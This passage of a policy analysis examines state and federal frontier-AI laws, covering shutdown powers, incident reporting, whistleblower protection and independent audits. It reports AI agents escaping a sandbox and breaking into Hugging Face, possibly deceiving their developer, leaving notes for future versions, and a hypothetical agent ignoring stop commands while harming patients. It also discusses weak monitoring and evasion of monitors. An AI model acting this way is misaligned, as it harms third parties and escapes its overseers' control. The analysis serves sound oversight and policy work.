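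Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown powers to brakes, which let cars go faster. The comparison suits a developer's own controls, because customers might well trust a model more if they knew its developer could stop it. They would have less reason to welcome a shutdown that the government could order without warning. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that does not show that they want the government to decide when to use it.

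A mistaken order can also weaken the defenses it is meant to protect. The think tank CEPA argued that the June order, which was supposed to prevent cyberattacks, hurt the people who defend against them, and that it angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could exempt particular users or purposes, such as hospitals and security teams, but the company would need to be able to identify them. In June, Anthropic could not separate users by nationality. Governments should therefore ask companies in advance which groups they can separate.

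The emergency provisions in the two federal bills would not compensate a company or its customers for a mistaken order. An agency that had to pay for, say, the second month of an unjustified order would have a reason to end it promptly, though full compensation might make officials too timid to order a shutdown.

### One state and a national service

A California shutdown order would affect people who never voted for the officials behind it. An effective order would have to stop the model everywhere, including for a hospital in Ohio, because blocking only Californians would not stop an agent from attacking computers elsewhere. Other states might then want the same power, and a company could receive conflicting orders to halt a model and to keep it running for essential services.

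Newsom replies that California is filling a gap left by the federal government. The state is also home to several of the largest developers, so its officials may be able to inspect a system and reach the responsible engineers faster than anyone else. These are good reasons to let a state act for a few days while the federal government does nothing, but weaker reasons for an order that lasts as long as state officials think the danger does. A fair compromise would let California order a halt for perhaps a week, require it to notify federal officials and other states immediately, and leave any extension to a judge who would have to consider the effects outside California.

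## Setting up an oversight agency and getting it information

Officials cannot order the shutdown of a dangerous model they don't know about. Developers hold most of the relevant information, so a law needs an agency that can understand that information and reporting rules that cover the right events. California and Illinois gave this job to their emergency agencies, and New York to its financial regulator. Two other California proposals would have created specialized bodies.

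### Five designs for an agency

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have created a five-member Board of Frontier Models and, under it, a Frontier Model Division, both within California's Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed three board members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the other two. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the division would have accredited auditors, updated the compute thresholds, advised the attorney general on violations and charged fees to cover its costs. Developers would have had to report incidents to the division within 72 hours.

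Later amendments abolished the division, sent the incident reports to the attorney general and enlarged the board to nine members. According to LegiPlex, the board's main remaining power was to approve regulations before they took effect. It could have blocked a bad rule, but without the incident reports it would have had less information to judge by.

SB 53 created no new regulator. An earlier draft would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law sends them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Developers and members of the public file reports through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The center also shares intelligence about cyberattacks and supports operators of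 critical infrastructure, and the Governor of California (2026) announced in August that the center would take on a new defense initiative focused on AI.

Cal OES is a sensible place to send an urgent warning, but it is a weak regulator. Its only rulemaking power is to designate federal reporting requirements that developers may follow instead of the state's. SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents or inspect developers, so it depends on what companies choose to put in their reports.

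The office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write any rules it needs to carry out the RAISE Act, including new reporting requirements after an incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California and notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The department's 2017 cybersecurity rule requires banks and insurers to report serious intrusions within 72 hours. The department has experience with short deadlines and reluctant companies, but much less with testing AI models.

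Illinois chose its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security as its oversight agency. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers must send incident reports to both this agency and the attorney general. California's law leaves it to Cal OES to pass reports on to the attorney general, so Illinois's attorney general gets them sooner.

California ballot initiative 25-0034 proposed the most powerful body, an AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members who would have needed expertise in AI, AI safety, corporate governance or the economics of technological change. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the commission could have certified companies' safety plans every year and conducted investigations. Companies would have had to notify it before increasing a model's capabilities, and it could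 have delayed the increase in limited circumstances.

The Attorney General of California issued the initiative's official title and summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), on February 4, 2026. The proponents could then start collecting signatures, for which California law gives them 180 days. The initiative apparently failed. The commission would have had the power to issue emergency orders, but two weeks after the November election UA.News reported that California still had no authority to shut down a model immediately.

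| Body | Expertise | Independence | Funding | Power to make rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Frontier Models (SB 1047, June 2024) | Seats for industry, open source and academia | Governor appoints three of five members | Fees charged by its division | Division updates the thresholds |
| Cal OES (California) | Emergencies and cybersecurity | Part of the governor's administration | State budget; no fee under SB 53 | Only to accept equivalent federal rules |
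| Department of Financial Services (New York) | Financial and cybersecurity regulation | Part of the governor's administration | Large developers pay its costs | Broad |
| Emergency Management Agency (Illinois) | Emergencies and homeland security | Part of the governor's administration | Large developers pay its costs | Sets filing procedures and designates equivalent federal rules |
| AI Safety Commission (initiative) | Required of every member | Separate state body | Fees, assessments and penalties | Broad |

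New York's design is the strongest of the three now in law. The office can correct a poor reporting rule without waiting for the legislature, and its budget does not compete with schools or hospitals. The design's weakness is the office's limited independence, since a governor who wants to attract AI companies could appoint a department head who asks them for little. A commission whose members serve fixed, staggered terms would resist that pressure better but take longer to set up.

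### Staff and money

Public staffing figures for Cal OES do not show how many people there can understand a technical report on a frontier model. The California Senate Budget Committee reports that the governor's budget for 2026-27 included $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the agency, with $2.2 billion of the money coming from the federal government. These totals cover work ranging from earthquake safety to grants for crime victims.

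A better guide is an estimate that California's Department of Justice made when SB 53 would still have sent incident reports to the attorney general. The department expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight positions, including lawyers, analysts and information technology specialists. The later figure is $250,000 a year per position, including the cost of outside consultants. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

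The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the proposed commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, at least ten times the Department of Justice's estimate. The commission would have had far more to do, since it would have reviewed safety plans and any planned increases in capability. It could have charged companies a fee of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. At the maximum rate, the fee would have raised $30 million from $6 billion in combined revenue.

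New York and Illinois charge each large developer a pro rata share of the cost of oversight. If New York's office spent $6 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. If two left the state, the others would pay $1.5 million each. Because so few companies pay, a legislature should let the office keep a reserve so that it doesn't have to cut staff if one leaves or refuses to pay.

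### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. Under SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, the term covers:

1. theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, if someone is hurt or killed as a result;
2. harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk becomes reality;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if it injures or kills someone;
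4. a frontier model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The first three require actual harm, so if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell the state until somebody was injured.

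The Hugging Face intrusion hurt nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But it was unclear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

Lawyers and reporters disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exception as covering the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment and, as far as anyone knows, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a broader reading would excuse almost anything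 a model did during any test.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without instructions has shown some of the ability needed for a catastrophic cyberattack. But nearly any improvement in hacking skill would show that too, and this intrusion fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The incident probably did not meet the definition, and a Cal OES official told legislators the same in August.

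This part of the definition is also circular. A developer may need a long investigation to learn whether a model deceived it or whether the risk has increased, but the state needs the report before it can ask for that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would make loss of control and theft of weights reportable even if they cause no harm. They would also add events that reveal unexpected capabilities in biology or hacking, or a failure of security. Wider coverage is reasonable because a report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally.

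A wider rule would bring in many more reports. In its November lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had by then made 27 such incidents public. It cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. If the numbers are right, the public did not know about roughly two-thirds of the incidents. Other developers may have had similar failures. KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any as of July, but nobody can tell whether their competitors had better controls or just didn't disclose their failures.

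Newsom asked state agencies in September to find a way to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The recommendations that followed in November include wider reporting, which Governor-elect Becerra has promised to pursue.

### When a report is due

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a hospital calls a developer to report that one of the developer's agents has overridden a drug pump and injured a patient. The agent is ignoring the developer's commands to stop and is still connected to other patients' pumps. The developer has lost control of a model that has injured someone, so this is a critical safety incident as soon as the hospital calls.

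In a slower version of the same case, the hospital reports only an unexplained overdose on Monday. At noon on Wednesday, the developer's logs show that the agent caused it and is still ignoring commands. The company's incident committee formally classifies the event at 9 a.m. the following Monday.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Due if all is clear on Monday, March 1 | Due in the slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
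| All three states, 24 hours | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | Thursday, March 4, noon |
| California proposal, 48 hours | Discovery, if the present trigger stays | Wednesday, March 3, 9 a.m. | Friday, March 5, noon, or Wednesday, March 10, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois, 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Saturday, March 6, noon |
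| New York, 72 hours | The same facts, or a determination that an incident has occurred | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Saturday, March 6, noon, or Thursday, March 11, 9 a.m. |
| California, 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Tuesday, March 16 | Thursday, March 18, or Tuesday, March 23 |

The developer sends the 24-hour notice to the police or another public safety agency, and sends the other reports to the state bodies described above. In New York, a 24-hour notice does not replace the later report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

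When a company takes time to classify an incident, an ambiguous trigger can create two possible reporting deadlines. New York's act counts 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred "or" from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If a company may choose between them, it can delay the report by postponing the committee meeting where it would make the determination. The office should use its rulemaking power to specify that the earlier date counts. California's law has a similar problem because its deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered an overdose but not yet a critical safety incident. Illinois's wording is the best of the three because the clock starts even if nobody at the company has reached a conclusion.

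More seriously, the 24-hour rule applies only if "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, and a loss of control does not count as one until it has injured someone. If the hospital's agent had overridden the pump and a nurse had noticed before any drug reached the patient, the developer would not have had to warn anyone, even if other patients were still connected. The definition of a critical safety incident should include a loss of control that is likely to cause injury.

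California's November recommendations would cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. That would help in the hospital case but would have made no difference in the Hugging Face intrusion. By Avcioglu's account, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on July 21. That would have beaten every state deadline, had any applied, though Hugging Face had already announced a break-in on July 16, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet for long. The more serious shortcomings are in which events must be reported and how much a report must contain.

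Short deadlines also have drawbacks. The engineers who know most about an incident are usually the ones trying to stop it, and a report written after two days may be wrong. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller account after the incident is over. SB 53 allows a developer to file an amended report but does not require one. A drafter should make the second report compulsory, perhaps after 30 days, and require the developer to explain how long it took to notice the problem, how it regained control and whether anything similar had happened before.

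### Reports on models used only inside the company

Developers often use their most capable models for months before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. All three states therefore require a large developer to send the agency a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In Illinois and New York, the developer and the agency must agree on any different schedule. In California, the developer can set another "reasonable" schedule itself if it notifies Cal OES in writing.

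The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that assesses less has less to summarize. A company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks, but the statutes set no minimum for how often or how thoroughly it must do so. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies therefore have an incentive to skip assessments or do them badly. A law could fix this by requiring quarterly assessments and listing a few questions they must answer, such as which tasks the model performs without supervision and how often it has got around a restriction.

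Regular reports give developers less reason to rush their tests before a launch than reports tied to a release date do, as the evaluation organization METR has argued. Regular reports would also suit California's proposal that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, because that figure is more informative as a trend than as a single number.

Confidentiality limits what California can do with internal-use summaries. Cal OES may share incident reports and employees' complaints with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries, and another clause restricts those to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators might therefore never see a summary that described a model learning to evade its monitors, even though they could act on it. New York's office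 may share such summaries with other agencies. This rule is better because the summaries are most useful to people who work on national security, and few of them work for a state.

### Registration

From January 1, 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement identifies the company, its offices in the state, its main owners and people the government can contact. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that a privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50 percent. Companies renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and each state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

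SB 53 does not require developers to register, so Cal OES must work out which companies owe it reports. This is difficult because most developers keep their training compute secret. A public register lets competitors, journalists and former employees notice which companies are missing from it.

The statements would be more useful if they covered models as well as owners. To respond to an escaped model, a state would need to know which frontier models a company is running, including unreleased ones, and which cloud providers host them. New York could probably require this information by rule. The company's contacts should also include someone who answers the phone at night and has authority to stop a model.

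### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a problem that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, or use a contract to prevent these disclosures.

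The procedural rules favor the employee. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform its directors every quarter.

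The law's main weakness is its narrow coverage. It does not cover an engineer who works on speed or cost and happens to discover a danger. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting that the company was breaking the law, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that broke no law. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53 shortly before it passed, and the November recommendations would restore them and add former employees. Illinois has adopted protections similar to California's. The RAISE Act has none, so workers in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers substantial dangers to public health and safety and extends to contractors.

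Insiders have already supplied information that the reporting system did not. After the Hugging Face intrusion, an anonymous OpenAI insider disclosed that related incidents "have been happening for a while", according to the newsletter attacksurfaceai. The insider reportedly alleged that agents had left notes for future versions of themselves. In an August letter, state attorneys general (2026) demanded OpenAI's records about such notes and any earlier intrusions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the attorneys general also asked the company to protect its employees from retaliation.

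### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two months later, on October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak described being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

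Public accounts do not show which side is right. The three were probably covered by SB 53 if their work included assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they would also have needed to disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and an ordinary disagreement about safety research might be neither. If Korbak's account is correct, the most serious obstacle is that the recipient was METR, a private nonprofit, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

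If one of the three had instead told a manager about a catastrophic danger, and this had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired the person anyway for mishandling information, its stated reason. It could do so only with strong evidence, such as proof that it had dismissed other people for similar conduct.

California's omission of evaluators is hard to justify. Its law expects large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and an evaluator who hears only the company's approved account can't assess that risk well. But a company has a legitimate interest in keeping its weights and security plans from leaking through informal conversations. A narrow amendment could protect employees who give safety information to an evaluator that the company has engaged and that is bound by confidentiality. The three researchers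 wrote in a letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the damage goes beyond their own jobs, because the state depends on the remaining employees for information.

### Duplicated agencies

A developer that operates in all three states would have to file four reports on the hospital incident, one each in California and New York and two in Illinois. It would also have to warn the authorities within 24 hours. Companies can reasonably object to doing all this while they are trying to contain a model.

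The burden is smaller than it sounds because the definitions match and the reports require the same few facts. A company can write one report that meets the shortest deadline and send it to every state. The states could make this official with a shared form. All three also let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, once the state has designated one. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. California can accept a federal rule that requires no report to the state, so Cal OES should insist on receiving copies before it designates one.

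### Weak capacity

Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have the resources or expertise to handle national security matters, and expect the federal government to take the lead on them. The reports that companies pay to produce do little for the public if nobody in the agency can interpret them.

An agency can be useful without matching a laboratory's research staff. Its first task is to spot a pattern, such as three companies reporting the same kind of escape in a month, and warn the others. A small team can do that with help from outside evaluators. Cal OES has begun to hire specialists, and a former Oxford researcher who contributed to Carnegie's guide, *Trust but Verify*, now works there. But expertise can't make up for missing legal powers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public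 information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a company can withhold information from an attorney general who has subpoena power, it has little reason to answer an emergency office that lacks it. Cal OES needs at least the power to ask follow-up questions and require answers.

### Capture

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk is high for AI because there are few companies and they employ most of the experts. Winshell reported that SB 53 lost several provisions after industry lobbying. People also move from policy work to the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie guide, has joined OpenAI. None of this is evidence of misconduct, but an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to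 regulate it leniently.

The design of SB 1047's board would have created a similar risk. In the five-member version, the industry and open-source members would have needed only one more vote for a majority. They could have contributed their valuable knowledge through an advisory committee, without voting on the rules for their own employers.

Fees are a smaller danger to the agency than dependence on a company's own account of events. A company that must pay its share of the office's costs cannot change the amount to reward a lenient decision or punish a strict one. Banning officials from joining a regulated developer for a year or two would not solve the second problem. The agency needs other sources to compare with the company's account, including whistleblowers, outside evaluators and the victims of an incident. In July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI noticed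 anything suspicious. SB 53 does not require developers to notify the companies their models have broken into, but such a rule would give the agency a second source.

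## Requiring independent audits

An outside auditor gives the state an independent account of a developer's conduct. Illinois is the only state that will require large frontier developers to hire one, starting in 2028. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. An audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor has to check.

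### Compliance, adequacy and safety

A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it promised in its framework, mostly by reading test records, minutes and internal rules. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework would control the risk if the company followed it, so the reviewer must judge the company's danger thresholds and safeguards. A safety evaluation tests the model itself, for instance by having experts try to get its help with a weapon.

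Illinois requires only a compliance audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this relatively modest and points out that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. A compliance audit is a reasonable place for a legislature to start, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without judging how good the test is. But an auditor can't find a violation when the wording doesn't require anything, as in a framework the center quotes, which says a company "may also solicit external expert input".

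### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois General Assembly set out this procedure in SB 315:

1. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an auditor every year.
2. The company chooses the auditor, which must have demonstrated competence and experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
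3. The auditor gets all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.
4. The auditor signs a report on whether the company has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, the company's internal controls, and the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest.
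5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general.

The audit required by the Illinois act covers the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements, but not the section on reporting incidents to the state. An auditor would look at how a company responds to incidents, because the company's framework must cover that, but would not have to check whether the company had told Illinois about them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act.

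The act gives the auditor access to "materials" but does not expressly let the auditor interview staff or run the model. An auditor might therefore read the minutes of a safety meeting without being able to ask attendees what they discussed. The act also sets no deadline for the audit report, and a drafter should add one. A company must hire an auditor each year, but the 30 days for publication start only when the auditor delivers the report, which could be well into 2029 for the first one.

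The state sees only the redacted report, even if it asks for more. Another clause exempts unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to have them sometimes. It would be simpler to let officials read the unredacted report at the company's office, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, will accept an equivalent federal regime in place of its own rules only if that regime includes independent audits.

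### Audit duties that lawmakers dropped

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits like those in Illinois, except that the auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's own safety requirements, including reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. An auditor could hardly have done that without judging whether the safeguards were adequate. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits, and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report.

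Legislators removed from SB 53 a requirement for yearly outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists three other California AI bills from 2025 that lost their audit provisions in the same way. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

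California has since required independent audits for a different risk, child safety. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September, applies to companies that operate companion chatbots, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports. The state still does not require an independent audit of models that could help design a pathogen.

### California's register and its verification organizations

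On September 9, Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of trustworthy auditors before anyone has to use them. AB 1405 sets the minimum requirements. From January 1, 2029, anyone in California who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must be registered with the Government Operations Agency. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, having any interest that would reasonably impair their objectivity, or assigning anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

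SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations. The state will designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and may suspend them for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor security. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gave the agency until 2028 to publish its criteria, but Newsom's September executive order moved the deadline to May 1, 2027.

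The law gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the meaning of the phrase is unclear.

### Licensed assessors in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use licensed outside assessors. In June, its sponsors had circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organizations under that draft, review their findings and refer violations to the Attorney General. Twice a year, a large developer would retain a licensed organization to check its compliance and assess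 whether its framework, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The organization would have access to staff and unredacted records.

| Measure | Must a frontier developer hire a reviewer? | What the reviewer checks | Who approves the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly | Compliance, including with the duty of reasonable care | Nobody, but the state would have written audit rules |
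| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the framework and disclosure duties | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Depends on what the client orders | Government Operations Agency |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Twice a year | Compliance and adequacy | Federal center |

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would establish independent verification as a field and make it possible to insure against frontier AI risks, by giving insurers the trusted third-party risk assessments they now lack. Insurers would have reason to scrutinize audits, since they would lose money by relying on a bad one. However, they would still have very little experience of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums.

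### What METR found at Anthropic

Much of the public evidence on outside review comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. On October 20, it published an assessment of Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by acting on aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes that argument in eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight", and they saw only the internal version of the report.

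The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

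This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees that the risk is low". If the models were safe because they were not capable enough, the finding may not hold for the next model, and a yearly audit could miss several releases. The point about monitoring is a good argument for unredacted access, because someone who read only the public report would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than the reviewers did.

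Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not change their conclusions.

METR got much deeper access for its next review. Anthropic gave it internal data over about eleven weeks and let it interview employees, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A compliance audit has to determine whether a company has crossed a threshold in its own policy, and here weeks of technical work did not produce a certain answer.

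This time Anthropic did redact material. Zvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Any audit law should give auditors that right, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main evidence.

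Review has also led to changes in what a company publishes. In May, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version along the lines they had discussed. Other companies have let outsiders in too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All of this work was voluntary, so it shows little about how a developer would treat an auditor it did not want.

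### When the company pays

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories because they want the laboratories to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The pressure Saurous described therefore exists even without a fee, and a commercial auditor would depend on the developer for income as well as access.

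METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion was unusually dependent on OpenAI. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages between them. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied, since a version of it had taken part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

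In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The post responds to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing "employee-like access". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges is right about authority, and a statute could fix that by giving the auditor a legal right of access. But METR published unflattering reviews a few weeks after the post, which is some evidence against the criticism of its independence.

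The laws deal with only part of this problem. Illinois and SB 813 both forbid audit fees that depend on the result, but neither stops a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more agreeable one the next year. Auditors therefore know that being strict could lose them the client.

### Letting the state assign auditors

Newsom's expert panel recommended in November that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, CalMatters reported. Under such a system, each developer could pay a standard fee into a fund, and the state could assign the developer an auditor from a list for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The developer could object to an auditor over a conflict of interest or a security risk, but could not dismiss one for a bad report.

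An experiment outside AI supports independent audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for some factories to have randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had their work checked by repeat measurements. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the improvement can't be attributed to random assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging a frontier model, and an auditor's mistakes about a model would be harder to catch.

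Having the state assign auditors would rely more on the state's judgment. Officials who do not understand the work could send the wrong firm, and a governor could send a hostile one to a company that had criticized the administration. Choosing at random among qualified firms would limit both risks, provided the list of firms is long enough. The panel also suggested a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, which is a poor idea while audits remain voluntary because it taxes the companies that agree to be audited.

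The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 experts who are independent of the developers. Since June, the panel has been able to issue an alert about a general-purpose model, which allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. According to TNW, a third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel is a useful addition to audits but cannot replace them, because it does not have people inside each company.

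### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California business groups wrote that AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacks standard procedures, rules of conduct and the resources for complex audits. NetChoice and other technology groups made the same argument against the Illinois bill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that a 2028 start date leaves time to prepare, and that the requirement will itself encourage people to enter the field.

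The number of auditors needed is small. Suppose six developers each need a yearly audit, and each audit occupies a team for eleven weeks, about the length of METR's deeper work at Anthropic. That comes to

6 × 11 = 66 team-weeks a year,

which two teams could manage with time to spare. Audits twice a year would take 132 team-weeks, or three teams. It is harder to find the people, since most of those who understand frontier models work for the companies that need auditing, or recently did. A rule against auditing a recent employer is necessary, but it makes the shortage worse.

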